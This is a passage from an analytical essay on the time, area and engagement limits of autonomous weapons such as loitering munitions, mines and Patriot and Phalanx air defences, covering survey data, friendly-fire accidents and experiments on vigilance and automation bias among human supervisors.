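The published times for the Harpy and the newer Harpy NG are not directly comparable. Scharre and Horowitz calculate that the Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours by dividing its range of 500 km by its top speed of 185 km/h. That time includes the flight to the search area. If the area were 200 km away, the munition would take 65 minutes to get there at top speed and have about 1 hour and 37 minutes left to search. Boulanin and Verbruggen give nine hours of loitering for the Harpy NG. Part of the apparent threefold increase may come from comparing a minimum flight time with a loitering time.

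Switching the seeker on only at the destination also reduces risk, because the munition cannot mistake anything it passes on the way for a target. This method dates back to the earliest guided weapons. In the Second World War, Germany's Zaunkönig torpedo ran straight for 400 metres before its seeker switched on to detect propeller noise.

Three Israeli munitions, the Harpy NG, the related Harop and the Orbiter 1K, can work either by themselves or with an operator. In the supervised mode, the operator watches through the munition's cameras and can call off an attack until a few seconds before impact. After calling off an attack, the operator can order the munition to destroy itself, keep searching or, in some cases, return to base. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that users seem to reserve the fully autonomous mode for attacks on air defences and to prefer supervision for high-value targets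 such as armoured vehicles. When Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in April 2016, it reportedly had an operator in the loop. Depending on the mode, the same munition can therefore act without the possibility of human intervention for hours or for only a few seconds.

### Mines that release a torpedo

Ordinary mines can stay active the longest and cover the smallest area. Scharre and Horowitz explain that discussions of autonomous weapons usually leave out mines because mines are simple and do not move, and because the people who lay them generally know the mined area. Even so, keeping control of a mine requires keeping accurate records and holding the territory around it.

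When a passing vessel triggers an encapsulated torpedo mine, a capsule opens and releases a torpedo, which homes in on a target nearby. The US Navy's CAPTOR, which was moored and designed to attack submarines, was a mine of this type. The people who lay such a mine choose its position and what will trigger it. It can then wait for months and attack once, all without supervision. If the war ends before it is triggered, someone has to find it. The mine can hit a target anywhere within the torpedo's range, whereas an ordinary mine only works against vessels that come close to it.

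Scharre and Horowitz think these mines are more like loitering munitions than ordinary mines. The United States has retired its own, but Russia and China still had one type, the PMK-2, in service in 2015.

### The limits side by side

Figures marked with an asterisk are based on manufacturers' claims. The areas and times are the maximums that each weapon's design or settings allow, and armed forces may order tighter limits.

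| Weapon | What a person sets | Time it may act | Area | Engagements | Can a person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle protection system | On or off | While switched on | Close surroundings of a moving vehicle | Until its projectiles run out | Yes, but too late for the current shot |
| Phalanx | Mode and speed limits | While in automatic mode | Surroundings of the ship | Until ammunition runs out | Yes |
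| Super aEgis II, automatic mode | Mode and position | While switched on | 28 km² by day* | Until ammunition runs out | Only with an operator supervising |
| Brimstone, area search | Area, altitude, minimum flight time | One missile flight | Assigned area | One per missile | Not in this mode |
| Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile | General area and class of target | One search flight | Wide area of sea | One | No |
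| Harpy | Route or area, priority of radars | At least 2.7 hours, including transit | Programmed area, within a 500 km range | One | No |
| Harpy NG, autonomous mode | Route or area, priority of radars | 9 hours of loitering | Programmed area | One | Not in this mode |
| Encapsulated torpedo mine | Position and trigger | Possibly months | Reach of the torpedo | One | No |

None of the weapons in the table has a wide cycle on all three measures. The guns can make many engagements but only near the object they protect, and the munitions that search for hours carry one warhead each. Long-range air-defence missiles in automatic mode come closest, because they cover a large area, can make many engagements and can stay switched on. A recoverable drone that searches for a day with several missiles and needs no approval, like the one in Scharre's thought experiment, would have a wider cycle still,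 because it would also leave its own side's territory.

### What the surveys counted

The dataset that Boulanin and Verbruggen built for SIPRI covered 381 military systems in April 2017, which 12 countries had deployed or were developing. Of these, 175 carried weapons, 195 did not, and the status of 11 was unclear. In 154 of the systems, software did at least some of the work of finding, tracking or selecting targets:

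- 50 helped a human operator, who decided on each attack.
- 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement.
- 31 helped an operator, but the sources did not reveal whether they could also attack by themselves.
- 24 were not known to carry weapons and passed information about targets to others.

Leaving out the last group, 130 armed systems had some automated targeting. Between 38% and 62% of them could attack by themselves, depending on how the 31 unclear cases are counted. The researchers tried to find three independent sources for each system, including trade guides, company websites, news articles and YouTube videos, and graded how reliable the information was.

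The 49 are also models, not individual weapons, and not all are in service. The dataset includes 17 vehicle protection systems, which are presumably among the 49 because all are designed to carry out the whole process by themselves. Of these 17, only seven were in use, six had never had a buyer or user, three were still in development and one had been retired.

The counting rules matter even more for how long a weapon acts without human intervention. Boulanin and Verbruggen included loitering munitions only if they could loiter for more than 30 minutes, which excludes small ones such as the American Switchblade, which can loiter for 10. They also excluded all guided munitions, a category in which they put encapsulated torpedo mines, because mapping them would have required a separate study. The dataset therefore omits some of the weapons that search for the shortest time and one of those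 that wait the longest. It is a useful guide to which kinds of weapon have automated targeting, but it can't be used to work out a typical time limit.

Counts of countries also disagree because they use different rules for what to include. Boulanin and Verbruggen found automatic air-defence systems in at least 89 countries. Scharre and Horowitz had earlier counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can fire under human supervision without first getting approval. The larger count appears on a map of countries with "automatic" or "semi-automatic" systems, so it probably includes some countries whose systems need an operator to approve each launch.

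*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 loitering munitions from 10 countries, including eight types from Israel and four from the United States. At least 16 states have acquired one or more of them. The catalogue lists each type's range, endurance and targets, and what the operator does. Three of the 24 mainly attack radars. The other 21 are mainly for use against armoured vehicles (eight in the report's headings, nine in its lists) or people (13 in the headings, 12 in the lists).

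The catalogue is not a representative sample, so its proportions don't show what armed forces own, let alone what they fire. Bode and Watts deliberately included munitions from both established and newer makers and munitions that armed forces had used in combat, along with several that never entered service. They left out weapons used by non-state groups. They also left out Iran's Shahed-136, partly because it is doubtful whether it counts as a loitering munition.

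Makers advertise most loitering munitions as having a human in the loop. The operator authorises the strike, watches over a data link and can call the attack off. Bode and Watts argue that sensor-based targeting on mobile weapons with growing range and endurance makes it harder to predict where, when and against whom the weapons will use force, and that control over particular targets may become "more nominal than meaningful". This worry is reasonable, but it concerns the quality of the operator's judgment, which a munition's design cannot settle, because two crews could use the same screen and abort button with very different amounts of care.

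### Which mode a crew used

A list of capabilities also can't show which mode a crew chose in combat. A photograph of wreckage may identify the munition, but it does not normally show whether someone approved the strike. Bode and Watts note that it remains unclear whether armed forces have fielded even the Harpy, the standard example of an autonomous weapon, in an autonomous mode. But Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the original Harpy as having only an autonomous mode. If Boulanin and Verbruggen are right, the uncertainty must be about whether anyone has used that version in war at all, or about its later variants.

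Makers have reasons both to overstate and to understate how autonomous their weapons are. Bode and Watts quote evidence to a British parliamentary committee that arms companies emphasise autonomy when selling their products and play it down in front of bodies such as the United Nations. Little information about the American Phoenix Ghost was public before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Taiwan seldom publishes the technical details of its drones. Companies across the industry advertise artificial intelligence heavily, but Bode and Watts found mentions of it in their sources for only two of the 24 munitions, the Turkish Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3.

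These gaps make the width of the decision cycle harder to establish than most technical details. Unlike its wingspan, a munition's decision cycle can change between flights because of a setting, a rule of engagement or a broken radio link, and most of the evidence for those is in military records that outsiders cannot check. Knowing what the weapons used in Libya and Ukraine were able to do therefore does not establish what happened there.

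### Moving for days without permission to fire

People also often confuse how long a machine can operate with how long it makes its own decisions. A cruise missile may fly for several hours, but if a person picked its target coordinates, it does not search for anything on the way.

Automated movement is far more common than automated attack. In the SIPRI dataset, 277 of the 336 systems that can move, or 82%, could direct at least some of their own movement, while only 49 of all 381 systems, or 13%, could definitely attack by themselves. Boulanin and Verbruggen point out, however, that most systems with so-called autonomous navigation just follow a series of coordinates that an operator has entered.

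Movement is easiest to automate at sea and in the air, where there are few obstacles. In theory, a vessel may be able to navigate alone for long periods just by following coordinates and avoiding collisions. In a US Navy exercise in 2016, one operator supervised 13 uncrewed boats as they worked together to identify, surround and harass an "enemy" vessel. The exercise tested how the boats moved and coordinated, so it does not show how long they could safely have been left to fire on their own.

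Suppose a navy put a gun on such a boat and required an operator to approve each shot. The boat could patrol for two weeks, but each decision cycle that ended in the use of force would contain only one engagement. If the navy then changed the software so that the gun could fire at anything matching a target profile, a single cycle could last two weeks and include as many engagements as the ammunition allowed. The boat would look the same, so an inspector would have to examine the software and the orders to detect the change.

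Endurance figures in brochures can be for flights without a warhead. Rafael, the Israeli maker of the small Spike Firefly, advertises 15 minutes in the air, or 30 if the user replaces the warhead with a second battery. The longer time applies only to reconnaissance.

The reasons for automating movement also encourage automatic attack. Enemies jam satellite navigation and radio links, and a munition that depends on either may become useless. The head of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, has said that more autonomy will reduce the effect of jamming on its munitions. Software that keeps a munition on course without a satellite signal leaves the decision to attack with the operator. But if the link to the operator also fails just before the strike, the user must either lose the munition or let it attack without approval. Armed forces that expect constant jamming will be under pressure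 to let it attack.

Newer loitering munitions do not all fly for longer than older ones. The first, from the 1980s and 1990s, were mostly large aircraft for attacks far behind enemy lines. Makers later turned to smaller ones for infantry, some of which fit in a backpack and fly for minutes. Yet Bode and Watts also cite a 2021 report by Daan Kayser for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, which found a trend towards operating for longer, over larger areas and against more kinds of target. Both can be true if small munitions have become more common while newer models have become more capable. The small ones raise a different concern, because soldiers use them close to the front line and in towns, where even a 15-minute flight may be long enough to encounter many civilians.

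### How armed forces use these weapons now

The ICRC's position paper of October 2025 describes present practice as fairly restrained. Armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Most of the weapons operate only where there are no civilians, or where barriers or other measures keep civilians out. Many of the weapons do not move. A human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene.

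The ICRC wants new legal restrictions on these weapons, so it has no obvious motive to make current practice look better than it is. But it gives no figures for "many" or "almost all", and for supervised defensive weapons it cites a paper by Scharre and Horowitz from ten years earlier. Its description fits close-in guns and vehicle protection systems well, and these make up much of the autonomous weaponry that armed forces own. It fits a Harpy much less well, except for the choice of target. "Supervised" also covers a system that a tank crew can switch off only after it has fired.

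Mines are the main exception. They are among the simplest of these weapons and have caused the most harm. The ICRC says that armed forces have used them with far fewer restrictions and with unacceptable consequences for civilians, which led states to agree on special rules for them. Wide decision cycles are therefore an old problem as well as a possible future one.

The ICRC also reports growing military interest in swarms, in wider use of AI for targeting, and in offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, for use against more types of target and in more situations. It warns that these trends could erode the present limits. The limits are vulnerable because they come largely from the tasks the weapons perform. Militaries have little reason to make a gun that protects a ship search beyond the horizon, so no rule was needed to prevent it. A munition built to look for targets can go as far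 as its fuel allows, so its users must set any tighter limit on its time and area.

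## Accidents with weapons in automatic modes

The best-documented accidents with weapons in automatic modes involve air defences, although people supervise these weapons and each engagement lasts only seconds. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires unless an operator stops it.

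### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, local time, while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew took the aircraft for an incoming missile and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both men in the Tornado.

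Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its failure to answer an identification challenge. The criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought they should have covered only the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler challenge that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had poor information about other aircraft in the air.

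The British inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the accidents for the army, and he and the inquiry may have timed different parts of the event. The crew might have been able to radio the neighbouring battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds. Waiting would probably have helped, because the inquiry thought that the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

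It is also doubtful that the weapon fired by itself. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile. The summary lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but there the word means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. If the crew gave the order, the decision cycle was as narrow as possible, and the failure was in how they reached their decision.

The American investigation put more weight on the aircraft's transponder than the British inquiry did. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder's failure and found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules. The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors.

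### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed on 2 April.

Radar interference had produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the system fired from the first launcher available. The order had therefore activated the weapon, and the director either did not know it would or forgot under pressure. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

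*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command instead concluded that operators at two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile. Hawley's own 2007 report also described the F/A-18 as misclassified. The disagreement affects the remedy, because if the track did not come from an aircraft, better identification of aircraft would not have removed it.

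Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An army board thought the tactical director had enough information to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this unfair and a case of hindsight bias. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report republished by NBC News Clone, says that the pilot radioed that he had seen two missiles launch and that, according to his father, they hit him in less than ten seconds. In that time the director would have had to realise that a launch had happened, start to doubt the track and get an abort order through. The investigation also found that soldiers had broken the procedures for readying the launchers, but the public summary gave no details.

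### Supervising a system that crews trusted

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry files, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

They traced the accidents to decisions made long before the war. Designers had automated what they could and left operators to "take care of" the rest, without establishing what the rest was or whether people could do it. Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The army assumed that operators would catch these errors, but never tested the assumption. Training consisted largely of drills, so crews became good at carrying out a launch but got little practice in questioning one. Hawley later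 concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He added that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect even a well-trained crew to supervise such a system reliably.

Hawley had some reason to see the accidents as proof that he was right, because he had warned the army about automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. The Defense Science Board (2005), an independent panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached much the same view. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. It recommended more operator involvement and control. It also criticised the electronic identification system, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and the weak links between air-defence units.

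Patriot did well at its main task, engaging all nine of the threatening ballistic missiles the panel counted, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of their 11 engagements (18%) were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or 20,500 for each friendly aircraft shot down. When friendly sorties outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, a system that misidentifies very few aircraft can still make nearly a fifth of its engagements by mistake.

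Automatic mode came from a setting with far fewer friendly aircraft. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that its logic was adapted from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. When the army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using this mode. That advice changed after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. By mid-2003 the army had reversed its advice again. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an army briefing that recommended manual operation.

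The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, imposed a stricter remedy. After the F/A-18 was shot down, it withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required specific permission for each engagement. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. No more ballistic missiles came during the campaign, so the restriction was never tested against them. Hawley still accepts automatic mode against a large salvo.

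More time alone would not have been enough. In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for time-critical defences. The British estimated that the crew that shot down the Tornado had 60 seconds. The crew had no second source of information to check the symbol against, and their training had given them little reason to look for one.

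The army changed its training, added more oversight of launch decisions, and told trainees to question the computer's classifications. Yet in an operational test of new Patriot software after the war, Hawley's team still saw mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft far too often. In 2017 he wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as scripted.

### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri

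On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American frigate Jarrett was supporting the battleship Missouri off Kuwait. A British destroyer had already shot down an Iraqi missile that day. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes a false alarm later that afternoon. Another British ship, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned that a missile was probably coming. Missouri launched a decoy cloud of radar-reflecting material, called chaff, which came down between the two American ships. Jarrett's crew had already set their Phalanx gun to engage automatically. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and some rounds hit Missouri.

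Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* reports four hits from two to three miles away and no injuries. It places the accident during the real missile attack, whereas The War Zone reports that Jarrett held fire during that attack because the missile was out of range. In both accounts, the gun was in an automatic mode and chaff set it off. It is not obvious why drifting chaff matched the target profile of a gun that fires at fast objects on course to hit the ship.

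Missouri was hit because it was behind the gun's target. A gun's perimeter usually covers the area in which it can hit a missile, but rounds that miss can travel beyond that area. Sailors could have stopped the gun after the first burst, but that burst had already hit the ship.

### Mines adrift in the Black Sea

Mines drifted unsupervised across the Black Sea after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Some had broken loose from their moorings. In late March, Turkish navy divers disarmed one near the northern entrance to the Bosphorus, some 600 km south of Odesa, and the Romanian navy dealt with another soon afterwards. Russia claimed that about 420 Ukrainian mines had come adrift. Ukraine accused Russia of releasing mines deliberately.

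A contact mine that has broken loose from its mooring may still work as designed, exploding when a hull touches it, but nothing keeps it in the area where it was laid. Whoever laid it may have considered the danger to ships only in that area, perhaps one closed to civilian traffic. That assessment no longer applies if the mine drifts to the entrance to the Bosphorus, where any passing tanker or fishing boat can set it off. A simple mine has no radio through which someone could disarm it, so anyone who wants to stop it must first find it.

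### Which limits would have helped

A shorter time in automatic mode would probably not have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because both Patriot crews believed at that moment that a missile was coming. A cap on the number of engagements would not have helped either, since the first engagement in each case was a mistake. The same is true of the USS Jarrett, whose crew had just received a warning of an attack.

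Limits on area look more promising for these three cases. The British inquiry noted that the Tornado might have flown a different route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were and which way they could fire. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors. If batteries may not fire into a corridor, an aircraft inside it is protected even when its transponder fails, though an enemy missile could use the same corridor. If Hawley is right that the battery fired at a false track in the F/A-18's case, the restriction would also have had to apply to the interceptor's own seeker. Jarrett's crew could have barred the gun from firing towards Missouri, but this would have left that side of their ship less well defended.

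The mines were moored to keep them within a small area, but their cables broke. A time limit would have been a useful backup, because a mine that disarms itself after a set period becomes safe wherever it has drifted. A mechanism that disarms the mine as soon as its cable breaks would be better still, provided it works after months in salt water.

### How far these cases can be trusted

These few accidents are not enough to calculate an accident rate, because nobody has published how many hours Phalanx guns have spent in automatic mode without an accident, or how many moored mines have stayed in place. The count of sorties in Iraq is a rare exception, but it doesn't show how many aircraft came within a Patriot's view. Near misses are easier to overlook than wreckage, so errors probably outnumber known accidents.

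Much of the evidence on Patriot is also secret. The Defense Science Board published only a short summary of its report, and some of the strongest criticism of the crews' training is public only because Hawley quoted phrases from classified inquiries. Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that engineers could at least reconstruct the failures of older rule-based systems such as Patriot, unlike those of software that learns from data. That may be true of the software alone, but the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the accidents.

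Investigators have also attributed some shootdowns of friendly aircraft mainly to human error. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American jets over the Red Sea and hit one. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that Navy investigators blamed miscommunication and a captain who had lost track of the situation. A fair comparison of crews with and without automatic modes would need their error rates in similar conditions, and no such figures are public. It would also need agreement on what counts as the machine's error. At Karbala, for example, where the F/A-18 went down, the radar created a false track, officers had left the batteries in automatic mode, and a person gave the order that released the missile.

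Even the type of weapon involved in an accident can be in dispute. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets, according to a US Central Command statement quoted in Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. All six crew members survived. Cumhuriyet's *Kuveyt’te üç F-15 savaş uçağı nasıl düşürüldü?* reported soon afterwards that anonymous sources pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter jet, while many experts suspected a Patriot battery.

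## Experiments on whether a supervisor can step in

Those who defend a wide decision cycle often promise that a person will watch the weapon and intervene if it goes wrong. The Patriot crews' accidents in Iraq are a reason to doubt this, but they are too few to show how often supervision fails. To stop a mistaken attack, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong and then trust their own judgment over the machine's. Psychologists have mostly studied these two abilities in separate experiments.

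### Attention during a long watch

In the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay to search for German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed submarines' blips on the screen more often the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, describes the simulated radar display he built, known as the Clock Test. A pointer moved round a dial in steps, and the observer had to report the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

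Mackworth published this result in 1948, and later researchers found the same "vigilance decrement" in many other tasks. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, includes results from three laboratories where about 30 signals appeared per hour. In one, the share of signals detected fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and 120 in the other.

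A nine-hour munition flight is more than four times as long as Mackworth's sessions, but the rarity of faults may matter more than the length of the watch. People detect frequent signals more reliably than rare ones, and a more reliable weapon gives its supervisor less practice at catching errors. In the hypothetical nine-hour search with 0.33 expected wrong matches, a wrong match occurs on average once in 27 hours of flying, about 800 times less often than the signals in those three laboratories.

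Observers also perform worse, and their performance declines faster, when they have to check more harmless events for the rare signal (for example, 30 a minute instead of five). This holds even when the proportion of signals stays the same.

Researchers still disagree about whether observers become worse at telling a signal from the background or only more reluctant to report one. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found only the reluctance, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Observers may also have looked away or started daydreaming. An armed force could counter reluctance by telling supervisors to press "stop" whenever they are in doubt, though this would mean more missed targets. The order wouldn't help a supervisor who isn't looking, and Norman Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

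### Watching several machines at once

The fan-out formula treats the number of machines per operator as a scheduling problem, but the operator also has to divide their attention. Experiments with several displays have given contradictory results. When Jerison asked observers to monitor three displays, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used six to 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although the observers missed many signals throughout.

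People also look more at the parts of a display where they expect signals. Someone supervising ten munitions would presumably concentrate on those over the most likely target area, and so might miss a wrong match by one of the others.

Supervisors can also lose *situational awareness*, their running grasp of what the machine is doing, what is around it and what will probably happen next. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, draws on earlier research suggesting that high automation reduces this awareness and makes intervention harder. It also cites Mary Cummings, who has written on automation bias in time-critical decision aids, to support the concern that time pressure and complexity can make human oversight "more formal than meaningful".

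A supervisor who last looked at a munition twenty minutes ago has to work out where it is and what it has been doing before deciding whether to stop it, which adds to the intervention time. The supervisor probably has more to work out after a long, uneventful watch, and frequent engagements shorten the time available.

### Accepting the machine's answer

A weapon could sound an alarm at every target match, so nobody has to spot it on a screen. The supervisor would then have to judge whether the match is right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite warning signs or available contrary evidence. People make errors of commission when they follow the machine's bad advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because it gave no alert.

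Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the AI or analyst as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and the recommendation was right or wrong at random.

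Participants who received a recommendation changed their answer 23% of the time. Random advice on a two-way choice agrees with a person's first answer about half the time, and few people change an answer that someone has just confirmed, so participants probably switched in nearly half of the cases where the advice disagreed with them. The predicted probability of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

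But the 23% includes people who corrected a mistake, so changing an answer isn't the same as automation bias. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. People who can barely do a task are fairly sensible to defer to an adviser that has reportedly had "extensive testing and training".

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the estimated chance of switching to a wrong AI answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians,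 after adjustment for practice scores and other differences. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians switched almost equally often for both.

Kahn and colleagues think military education helps explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and the civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot.

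In both groups, participants apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, much more often than they followed wrong advice. The 45% figure looks doubtful. The count should include only rounds in which the AI's advice differed from the participant's first answer, but its total of 1,592 civilian rounds is close to the number expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9, the share of conditions with an AI adviser, is 1,560). Many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice may therefore already have had the right answer. If so, the figures for wrong advice also understate how often people give way when AI advice contradicts their own answer.

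A supervisor can cause deaths by rejecting a system's good advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

### When people cannot check the answer

People deferred far more in an experiment that gave them nothing to check. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 students played a drone operator. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images flash past, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the students had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random.

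When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their answer in 58% of cases and their decision about firing a missile in 62%. Their first answers had been right 72% of the time, but accuracy fell to 54% when the robot disagreed. The researchers had reminded the students that mistakes could kill children and let them study the unmarked image for as long as they liked, so haste can't fully explain the result. The extra time gave them no new evidence, whereas the cadets could compare a wing with a guide. The experiments differ in other ways too, but independent evidence may help a supervisor more than a few extra seconds.

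Months of working with a machine may not help people resist its advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months working in a simulated command post with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answer, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 changed again. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed only because the researchers kept asking. The experiment tested moral advice, not supervision of a weapon, but the cadets seemed no more wary of the robot than of the human.

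A faster pace of decisions probably increases automation bias, although there is little direct evidence. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the harder rounds raised switching after AI advice by 3.5 percentage points, but they also raised switching after human advice by 4.1 points, and they changed both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that deadlines push people towards quick judgments that stay close to the machine's suggestion. It cites press reports in which an anonymous Israeli source described spending about 20 seconds on each target that software had recommended in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think that reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong.

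Amoroso and colleagues also point to a motive for not intervening that is unrelated to speed. An operator will take the blame for an override that goes badly, but can blame the machine after letting a bad recommendation through.

### Students, short sessions and no danger

Nobody in these experiments was in danger, and most of the participants were students or other civilians. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to show how automation bias affects someone after six hours on watch. Fear might sharpen a supervisor's attention or, as on the Vincennes, impair their judgment. The evidence for a decline in vigilance is stronger, because radar observers showed it in wartime before Mackworth reproduced it in a laboratory.

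The aircraft and drone experiments also gave participants an easier role than a weapon's supervisor has. The machine made a recommendation, and the person had the final say. A supervised autonomous weapon attacks unless someone objects, so an operator who hesitates in effect lets it fire. The typical mistake would be an error of omission, which Kahn and colleagues' design could not measure. They cite research that found people consider harmful inaction less blameworthy than harmful action, which could make it even easier to let the weapon continue. These surveys may therefore underestimate how often supervisors of such weapons would err.

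### Better displays and better training

Laboratory evidence supports using better displays to help people notice signals. Observers detect more signals when these are stronger, last longer (up to about four seconds) or combine sound and image. In one experiment, making the sounds louder halfway through the session improved detection for the rest of it. But a display can only highlight problems that the machine detects. If a weapon misclassifies a fishing boat as a patrol boat, its display will show the false match exactly as it would a true one.

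Some designers therefore want the display to show how the machine reached its answer. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, considers such efforts important but warns that they make the interaction more complex and can weaken human control. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to verify the machine's output independently, and that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. A second sensor may help a supervisor more than a fuller account of what the first one detected.

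But independent checks take time. Amoroso and colleagues make this point about nuclear early warning, where a missile usually arrives within 30 minutes of launch. AI might detect the launch sooner, but officials could spend all the time gained checking whether the detection was right.

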